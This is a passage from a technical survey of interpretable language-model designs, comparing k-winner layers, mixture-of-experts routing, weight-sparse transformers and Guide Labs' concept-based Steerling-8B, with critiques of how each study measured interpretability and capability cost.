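The TopK layer has eight times as many weights as the ordinary layer and needs four times as many multiplications, nearly all of them to find the k strongest units. If it could identify those units without any multiplications, it would need less than 1% as many as the ordinary layer.

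### Finding the winners cheaply

Several k-winner models are designed mainly for this saving. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses about half of a layer's input numbers to score every unit, then processes the other half only for the winners. With 8% of units active, a standard TopK layer needs 54% of an ordinary MLP's multiplications, while this design needs about 31%.

Sorting the scores can make training up to ten times slower, so You and colleagues instead calculate a threshold from the scores' average and standard deviation. The units still compete, because raising one high score raises the threshold for the others. Their model, trained with the recipe for Google's Gemma 2, performed almost as well as the original on standard tests. It also limited attention to 256 tokens, and needed 2.5 times less computation overall. This shows that a model can keep only its strongest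 units with little loss of performance when 8% are active, but the main model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps only 0.1%.

According to pccx's technical description *Gemma 3N*, Google's Gemma 3n uses a similar threshold in the first ten of its 35 layers, keeping about 5% of the activations that control each MLP. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) also uses winner rules to save energy in models whose units communicate through brief pulses.

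In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) further reduced the computation needed to search for units by giving each unit an address made of one entry from each of two lists. Two lists of 1,000 entries can address a million units, so this computation grows much more slowly than the number of units. A small network scores the entries, and the layer uses these scores, rather than the strength of each unit's own response, to pick eight units in each of several parallel groups.

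When trained with the same amount of computation, Schug's models predicted text better than ordinary ones at all four budgets tested. The largest had about 4 billion parameters and used less than 0.1% of its MLP-layer parameters for each token. The comparison counted arithmetic operations, not running time, and current hardware handles sparse computation less efficiently than dense computation. Still, the result shows that a strict winner rule can reduce the computation needed to reach a given performance, though it requires many more parameters.

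Schug studied what sets of winning units represent, rather than what single units represent. In a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, characters' names activated similar sets, and the sets closest to the one for "dog" included those for other animals. Replacing the winners with those from a different prompt moderately changed the model's recall of simple facts, such as the turtle being slow. The meaning may therefore lie in the combination of units, and each unit could still belong to many unrelated sets.

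### Compressing the units into an ordinary layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to study how polysemantic units arise. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 units to imitate the main model's middle layer, which has 8,192 competing units. The copy had a normalized squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect match.

They then measured how active the copy's units were, on average, when each TopK unit was active, and the reverse. About 20 of the copy's units accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one TopK unit, but it took about 150 TopK units to account for the same share for one of the copy's units. One of the copy's units combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", expressions of time after "upon", and "again" or "in" after "together".

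These numbers are consistent with superposition. If each feature uses 20 units and there are eight times as many features as units, each unit has to represent about 160 features. The copy's weights also support this, since each unit's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of its associated TopK units, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version.

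The method of matching units may still exaggerate the mixing. If two TopK units usually fire together, both will seem associated with a unit in the copy that represents only one of them. This also weakens the study's finding that TopK units share more of the copy's units when they often fire together. Their averages come largely from the same tokens, so they would look similar anyway.

The experiment shows that training a smaller layer to copy single-meaning units can produce polysemantic ones. It doesn't show that ordinary models become polysemantic this way, since they aren't trained to copy a sparse layer. But the ordinary model that matched the main TopK model's loss also had 1,024 units per layer, which suggests that giving these features their own units takes roughly the TopK model's eightfold width.

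### Recovering units that researchers already know

The model also allows an unusually direct test of SAEs, because each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE to reconstruct the middle layer's output and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. They gave both the correct numbers of entries and winners. For each true direction, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary.

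The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The best match among 8,192 random directions would be about 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher with four or 16 winners, and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka methods, over three training runs each.

The SAE failed to recover most of the directions accurately even though its main assumption was exactly true. Many dictionaries can rebuild the outputs fairly well. The transcoder probably did better because it also had to learn which inputs activate each unit. This is an argument for building competition into a model, because researchers can then read its units directly instead of trying to infer them afterwards.

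### Features outside the competition

Korznikov and colleagues left attention and the residual stream unrestricted, and attention kept working in their circuit tests. Takahashi and colleagues restricted the layers' outputs but not attention, the MLPs' hidden units or the last two layers. Entropy rose sharply in those two layers, so features that the rule had separated may have mixed again. Neither team searched the unrestricted parts for features and compared the results with an ordinary model. Neither team set the weak activations to zero to see whether the model relied on them.

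*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) extended the competition to attention, but only during training. Extra gates selected one to eight units, and the model learned to predict text both with and without the rest. The team then removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer with about 3 million parameters.

The average score for automatic descriptions of units rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in the one version tested. The circuit for identifying a sentence's indirect object shrank from 79 connections to between 30 and 70, depending on the version. But perplexity on TinyStories rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, which is an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.20 nats. That is a large increase for a small improvement in a score that Huang and colleagues showed to be unreliable. Competition only during training seems to affect single units much less than a rule that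 stays in place afterward, although the two studies used different scores.

All 35 models in the Sparse Transformer study started from the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs. Children's stories are also a favourable test, because they use simple language and contain few rare facts. A layer with 8,192 units may have nearly enough for every feature, and in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, single-meaning units reduced performance only slightly under those conditions. The web text used by Takahashi and colleagues probably contains far more features than their models had units, and the rule reduced performance much more in those models.

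## Competition between experts (2025–2026)

Most of the k-winner language models were small experiments, but many of the largest models already use another kind of competition. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, groups of units called experts compete, and only a few run for each token. Developers adopted the design because it saves computation. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all MoEs. If this competition also makes units easier to interpret, developers get that benefit without giving up anything extra.

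### How experts compete

Each expert is a small MLP with its own weights. For each token, the layer:

1. computes a score for every expert from the residual stream, using a small set of learned weights called the router
2. selects the experts with the highest scores
3. turns the winners' scores into weights, usually with softmax
4. runs only the winners, multiplies each one's output by its weight, and adds up the results

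Suppose four experts have scores of (2, 1, 0.5, 0.1) and two can win. Softmax over the winners gives the first expert a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. If the third expert's score rises to 1.5, it replaces the second. Every unit in the second expert then drops to zero, although that expert's input hasn't changed.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which each unit's activation is multiplied by its expert's weight. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 units, split into 128 experts of 768, and runs eight experts per token. Up to 6,144 units can therefore be active at once, compared with eight of 8,192 in the main TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues. Units within a selected expert don't compete with one another. The router also selects experts before any unit has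 responded, so the unit that would have responded most strongly may be in an expert that wasn't selected.

An expert that never wins learns nothing, like a dead unit. To prevent this, developers usually add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Like the "conscience" of the 1980s, this penalty can push unrelated topics into the same expert.

### Less overlap in toy models

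*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested whether experts reduce superposition in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild the features. An ordinary network used all 20 numbers for every input. The mixture-of-experts networks divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used only 4 or 5 numbers for each input. Superposition was greatest in the ordinary network and fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts share no numbers, so their directions can't overlap.

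Chaudhari and colleagues call this greater monosemanticity, but they measured only how much the features' directions overlapped. Features can be perpendicular to one another without lining up with individual units, so the result doesn't show that individual units had one meaning.

The ordinary network also had a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, however rare the features were, although the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The difference isn't a fair measure of the capability tax, because the MoE networks used about a quarter as many numbers per input.

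It is unclear whether the share of experts that run matters in itself. In this comparison, the share stayed at 20–25% while the number of experts changed. Other tests varied the share by running one expert from a total of one, two or three, but each added expert also made the network larger.

In principle, an MoE can avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features. With 100 features and at most five present at once, that would take about 75 million experts. Each expert would represent a combination, like the "red square" unit in a layer with one winner.

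Trained toy experts separated features much less cleanly. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 39% of the experts represented exactly one feature without overlap, and 46% represented none. The router did tend to send the specialists inputs that matched their feature. An expert with exactly one non-overlapping feature handled about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature.

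### Probing 12 language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, April 2026) compared units in six MoE language models with units in six ordinary ones. It used sparse probing to look for 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics), computer code, and simple properties of text such as consisting only of digits.

For each concept, they trained probes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units on every MLP in the ordinary models and every expert in the MoEs, and compared the best result from each model. The MoEs did better in all four categories of concept. Their advantage was largest with a single unit, which often detected a concept almost perfectly.

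OLMoE scored well above OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family, although both have about 7 billion parameters. OLMoE uses about 1 billion of them for each token, while OLMo-7B uses them all. This comparison addresses the objection that MoEs simply have more parameters.

Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of them, beat the ordinary models but did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparser routing makes units more monosemantic, and suggested that this trend might eventually eliminate the interpretability tax. But the two models also differ in training and in expert size (14,336 units per expert in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3).

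### An easier test for experts

The probes for an expert used only the tokens that the router sent to it. Herbst and colleagues did this to study what an expert represents once the router has made a rough selection. But it gives the MoEs an advantage. If 2,500 tokens fit a concept and an expert receives 200 of them, a unit that fires on exactly those 200 gets a perfect F1 score. A unit in an ordinary model would have to fire on all 2,500 for the same score. Measured over all the tokens, the expert's unit would have an F1 of 0.15.

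The filter can also unbalance the examples. The researchers started with equal numbers of tokens that did and didn't fit the concept, then removed the tokens routed to other experts. If 90% of the remaining tokens fit the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95.

Finally, choosing the best expert favours models with many experts, especially if each expert is tested on few tokens. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, a quarter of them reserved for testing. The table shows how much luck could matter if every MLP or expert really had an accuracy of 80%. It assumes that the router divides tokens evenly, that errors are independent, and that researchers pick the best expert by its score on the test tokens.

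| Model | Share of experts that run | MLPs or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each | Best accuracy expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (ordinary) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Luck alone would rank the ordinary model, Mixtral and Qwen3 in the same order as the study did, so the trend is weak evidence that sparser routing changes the units. The differences between the real models may still be partly or even mostly genuine, since their errors aren't independent.

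### When the router does the sorting

A better test would group the tokens in some other way and check whether units look just as selective. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) reported such a test as part of a study of how many units models need for each token. Units in experts looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two MoE models, grouping the same tokens with k-means instead of the router made the units look almost as selective.

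The check covered only two models, and only their strongest activations. inneratom-ai had not yet run it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the subject of a separate 2026 study of how few units a model needs. That model's choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may differ there.

Suppose a unit's weights make it respond to both French and Python code, but the router sends only Python to the unit's expert. In the working model, the unit is active only on Python, so later layers never receive a response to French from it. In that sense the unit has one meaning. But its weights are still mixed, and it would respond to French if an unusual input caused the router to send some there. To understand the unit, a researcher therefore also has to understand the router.

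Sorting an ordinary model's tokens with k-means could make a similar unit look just as selective within each group. But the unit would still respond to both French and Python, and later layers would receive both responses.

Routing only partly explains which units matter. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the units of six MoE models by how much they contributed to a layer's output on text from domains such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of units, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

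Some of the overlap within a domain arises because the router picks the same experts each time. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if the top units within each expert were chosen at random, keeping the number per expert the same. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the same units within an expert also tended to matter across samples. This shows that units specialise by domain, but a domain such as medicine is far too broad to count as one meaning.

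### Whole experts and paths

Herbst and colleagues also tried to interpret whole experts. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash describe each expert from 20 short passages in which the expert's output was especially large. Gemini then used the description to distinguish ten more such passages from ten chosen for other experts. For most experts, its F1 score was above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

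These descriptions have the same weakness as the SoLU ratings, because all the passages for an expert came from its 40 strongest, out of roughly 60,000. An average OLMoE expert handles an eighth of all tokens, so it almost certainly does much more than its description covers. Even the strongest passages could lead to a misleading description. Gemini described one expert as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed ordinary words, file paths and web addresses.

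To test whether the descriptions matched what experts do, Herbst and colleagues used them to write new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. They measured how strongly each expert in a layer pushed the model towards an expected word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert with the matching description was among the top eight of 64, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture part of what experts do. The control was less informative, because the experts were inactive in 80% of cases when the prompt was for another expert, while a random OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens.

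Ye and colleagues argue that single experts are polysemantic and that researchers should instead study paths, the sequences of top-scoring experts that tokens pass through. They followed about 10 million tokens through nine layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that took identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

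Nine layers of 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so the meaning could lie in the combination of winning experts, as with the sets of units in Schug's models.

Sorting tokens without the router again gave interpretable groups. Ye and colleagues applied k-means to the residual stream at each of the nine layers and grouped tokens that always fell into the same clusters. An automatic check rated at least 95% of the sampled groups as interpretable, but most groups mostly repeated one token, and a sample of ten tokens from a group contained 1.4 distinct tokens on average. When k-means used only the part of the stream that affects the router, the groups were about as interpretable but averaged 4.3 distinct tokens. Interpretable groups alone are therefore weak evidence for routing, but the information the router uses seems to reflect a token's role more than its spelling.

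### Experts designed to be interpretable

Two groups changed the MoE design to make models more interpretable. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X model uses ReLU in its experts, so many units in the winning experts also output zero. Its router picks the experts that it predicts will have the fewest active units.

The router estimates how many of each expert's units would be active without running the expert, because running them all would lose the compute savings of an MoE. The estimate treats the expert's pre-activations as a bell curve, with a mean and spread predicted from the token and the expert's weights. If the predicted mean is one standard deviation below zero, for example, about 16% of the expert's units should be active.

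*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) instead increases the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so Monet builds them by combining parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and each of the 512 × 512 combinations is an expert. Another version splits each expert into left and right parts.

Yang and colleagues compared both designs with others by training small models on records of chess games. Chess makes interpretability easier to measure because the correct state of the board is known. For each property of the board, they find the unit that detects it best, and their coverage score is the average of these units' F1 scores. A reconstruction score measures how well the board can be rebuilt from the units. Units in losing experts count as zero, so this test also includes tokens that an expert doesn't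 receive.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right parts | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

A standard MoE, which was not designed for interpretability, scored well above the ordinary model at about the same loss. Compared with the standard MoE, MoE-X barely raised coverage but improved reconstruction. Most of that improvement came from ReLU, which raised reconstruction to 0.829 even with a standard router. SoLU scored below the ordinary model on both measures, which adds to the doubts about its original ratings.

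The models used the same number of parameters for each token, but the standard MoE and MoE-X had 16,384 units per layer, while the ordinary model had 4,096. The extra units give the MoEs more chances to contain a good detector for each property. In the paper's preliminary experiments, an ordinary model with 8,192 units per layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The settings may have differed, but this suggests that width could explain much of the gain in coverage. An MoE can still provide that width with less computation per token than an equally wide ordinary model.

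Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text. They tested descriptions of 1,000 units on passages from across the units' full range of activation. The smaller version's units did about as well as the entries of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and the larger version's did better.

MoE-X also predicted text better than GPT-2, but this doesn't show that its interpretability was free. The smaller MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million. A standard MoE of the same size is a fairer comparison:

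| Perplexity (lower is better) | Standard MoE, small | MoE-X, small | Standard MoE, medium | MoE-X, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 18.36 | 19.42 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
| LAMBADA | 27.63 | 28.11 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

The smaller MoE-X did worse than a standard MoE on three of the four datasets, and the larger one did worse on two. The loss in performance therefore seems small, and may disappear in larger models.

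Park and colleagues compared Monet with ordinary models that had slightly fewer parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. Across eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the better version of Monet scored on average 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower when the prompt contained no examples, and 0.7 to 1.7 points lower when it contained five. This small gap in capability appeared at all three sizes tested, up to about 4 billion parameters.

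Their evidence for interpretability is mainly selected examples and the effects of removing experts. One expert responded to US states, another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a third to "Bay" in "Bay Area" but also to "Water" in the names of water authorities.

The removal experiments are more convincing. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts associated with Python lowered the success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems, but by an average of only 1.1 points on problems in five other languages. Deleting the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic response to toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, without lowering average performance on the eight tests. These results show that related knowledge is concentrated in groups of experts, but not that each expert has one meaning.

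Monet's low scores on chess may be due to the way it builds each expert from two halves. When the router selects first halves 3 and 7 and second halves 20 and 40, all four combinations become active. If expert (3, 20) represents chemistry and expert (7, 40) represents law, a text about both subjects also activates (3, 40) and (7, 20), whatever they represent. Yang and colleagues suspect that this dependence between experts makes Monet's units harder to interpret, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

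## The cost of other language models built to be interpretable (2025–2026)

Language models can also be built to be interpretable without making units compete. One design limits the connections between units, and needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. Another expresses each prediction in terms of named concepts. It seems to need much less computing than the first, but most of its network remains as hard to interpret as an ordinary model's.

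### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The training procedure kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and gradually reduced how many it kept over the first half of training.

Spreading a concept over many units then uses up scarce connections to the residual stream. As explained earlier, limiting connections doesn't make units compete.

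The models do contain some competition, however. At many points, including the MLP units, a winner rule keeps only the quarter of activations furthest from zero. The main TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues is much stricter, keeping eight units out of 8,192. When Gao and colleagues varied the rule and held the number of weights constant, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

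They observed that feature quality seems closely related to activation sparsity, and that sparse weights let more units be active before features became polysemantic. Sparse weights also concentrated activity in the residual stream, although no rule limited activity there. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity therefore seem to reinforce each other, and the models' interpretability may not be due to sparse weights alone.

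### Circuits 16 times smaller

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The search could delete any MLP unit, any attention channel, and any single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, by fixing it at its average activation on ordinary code. It minimised the loss on the task plus a penalty on the number of elements left. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% on the correct token. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining elements.

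Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One MLP unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

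Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This suggested that the model would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens would dilute the average. The model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. Knowing when an element is active may also not be enough to understand it, since here the strength of the signal represents the depth.

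The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Some elements of the quotation-mark circuit had other meanings elsewhere in the data. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several elements that also did other things, though much less than in dense models.

### Circuits that the model may not use

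Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits that the full model didn't use.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would do a nonsensical task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found one with about 30 elements that was over 95% accurate. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 elements.

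Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The search used only examples with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

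Drori set deleted elements to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average but may also have made the circuits less faithful. The results cast doubt on the search rather than on sparse training, but they still make the 16-fold figure harder to interpret, because it may partly measure how easily the search can find a working circuit in each model.

### Interpreting single weights

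In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by testing weights without choosing a task first. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models, set each one to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", and the researchers kept the best.

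Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an increase of at most 0.00025, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of at least 0.00075. A rule fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens. The strictest test repeated this on ten new text samples and counted only weights whose rules passed reliably.

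| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The third model is the best control because Drori trained it as the dense counterpart of the second. It has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights as the second, so it contains more interpretable weights in total. But anyone who wants to understand the whole model also has to explain the other 98.5% of its weights.

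Part of the gap may come from measurement, because few single weights in the dense models had a large effect, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. But the rules for those few influential weights also held up less well on new text.

A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most rules concerned only the current token or its immediate neighbours, so the test would miss weights with more abstract roles. Even in the sparse models, 85–90% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

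The test also shows that a unit with one simple label can have several functions. One unit in the Python model fired mainly on numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate rules, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### The price of sparse weights

At a fixed width, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because the same number of connections could be placed in more positions. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

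Other measures of interpretability can favour models with more nonzero weights. When Gao and colleagues restricted each element of a circuit to two possible values, circuits from these models generally worked better.

Wide sparse models are very expensive. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. There are several reasons for this:

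- Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. Skipping zeros therefore can't pay off unless fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, and in practice the threshold was about 1%.
- Training has to calculate a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, because any of them could grow enough to replace a current winner.
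- Models learn better if they start dense and become sparse gradually, so much of the training can't benefit from sparsity.
- Many units die during training.

Better software could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips couldn't eliminate it. A chip that handles scattered weights needs extra wiring to send each one to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

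They also found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team describes the expense of training as a "terrible cost" that the team accepted because the circuits are so clean.

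### Equal loss, equal parameters or equal compute

How much capability an interpretable model loses relative to an ordinary one depends on what the two models have in common. For example, an ordinary model with 10 million weights and a weight-sparse model with 10 million nonzero weights spread over a billion positions have the same number of nonzero weights but differ in total size.

| Quantity | Ordinary | Weight-sparse |
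|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 10 million | 10 million |
| Multiplications per token, skipping zeros | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total positions for weights | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Multiplications per token, including zeros | 10 million | 1 billion |

If we compare models with equal numbers of nonzero weights, sparsity seems to cause no loss in performance and may even improve it, since training can select which connections to keep. If we count the zero weights too, we have to compare the sparse model with an ordinary model that has a billion nonzero weights, which should do much better.

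A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as an ordinary model of equal ability. If this factor is the same at every scale and training compute grows with the square of model size, a weight-sparse model would only match an ordinary model about a tenth to a thirtieth the size of the one that the same compute could train. Under the illustrative scaling law given earlier, an ordinary model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.50, and a weight-sparse model trained with the same compute would have a loss of about 3.0 to 3.3.

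Competition seems to carry a far smaller penalty by comparison. SoLU with the extra LayerNorm had almost none, and the main TopK model needed four times as many multiplications in its MLP layers as an ordinary model with the same loss. But the designs offer different benefits. The main purpose of sparse weights was to trace how units work together, and a TopK unit with a good description doesn't necessarily have few connections.

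### Bridges to an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense models, which would keep their full ability. They trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual-stream activations.

Besides training for accurate translation, the researchers run hybrids in which one model computes the layers before a bridge and the other computes the layers after it. They train the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. This encourages the sparse model to carry out similar steps at the same depth as the dense model, as well as reach the same answers.

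In a test with two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, the researchers found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

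These are two hand-picked examples in tiny models, so they show only that the method can work. A bridged model still requires the extra compute of sparse training. To limit this, Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

### Predictions made of named concepts

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, has a layer of concepts just before its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. (It is a diffusion model, which fills in blocks of 64 masked tokens instead of always writing the next one.) The layer splits the final activation vector h into three parts:

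h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model has over 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. An automated system labelled the training text with the named concepts, and the model learned to predict these labels. It learned the unnamed concepts without labels. Each concept contributes a fixed direction multiplied by its activation, so its effect on the score of any output token can be calculated exactly.

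At first, the concepts didn't compete. Later in training, Guide Labs applied a k-winners rule that kept only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones for each token.

The residual is whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original h. The model loses no information when it runs, just as a model with an SAE loses none if the reconstruction error is added back. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, Madsen and colleagues randomly removed it during training. They decided to keep the residual after accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing would score 25%) when they removed it permanently from a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

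In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction. For example, if named concepts add 2 to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 7 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' combined share is 90%, but the named concepts' share is only 20%. The layers that compute h are still an ordinary transformer, so the method shows which concepts support an answer but not how the model arrived at them.

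### Steerling's capability gap

In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reported that the model performed within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Madsen and colleagues later compared it with six open models of similar size on seven tests. Steerling averaged 51.6% and the others 57.8%, a relative gap of about 11%. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

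Some gaps are larger than the average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling scored 46.4%, while the four strongest models scored between 63.7% and 65.9%. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, against 45.4% for five other tuned models.

These comparisons can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in training data, compute and design. LLaDA 8B, the only other diffusion model, averaged 61.8% on the first set of tests, but it used more compute.

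Madsen and colleagues ran a better test at smaller sizes, training models with and without the concept layer on the same text. They concluded that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in how performance scales with compute. But the concept library makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling. This probably makes the smallest concept models unusually bad, which makes performance seem to improve faster with size than it really does.

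The fitted curves suggest that, with unlimited compute and data, the diffusion models would reach a lower loss with concepts (1.94) than without them (2.66), but the margins of error are wide and overlap. Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same text, so how much the concepts reduce performance at that size is unknown.

### Whether the concepts give control

Guide Labs tested whether it could steer the model to write about a concept by adding that concept's direction inside the model. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering the finished base model scored 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt, which Guide Labs tested on an earlier version of the model, scored lower for presence (0.91) but higher for quality (1.59).

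An outside test found little useful control over Steerling-8B. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those in danger. The model missed 85 of 132 hazards in a set of cases written by a physician. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.

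The best of the main settings, which switched these concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

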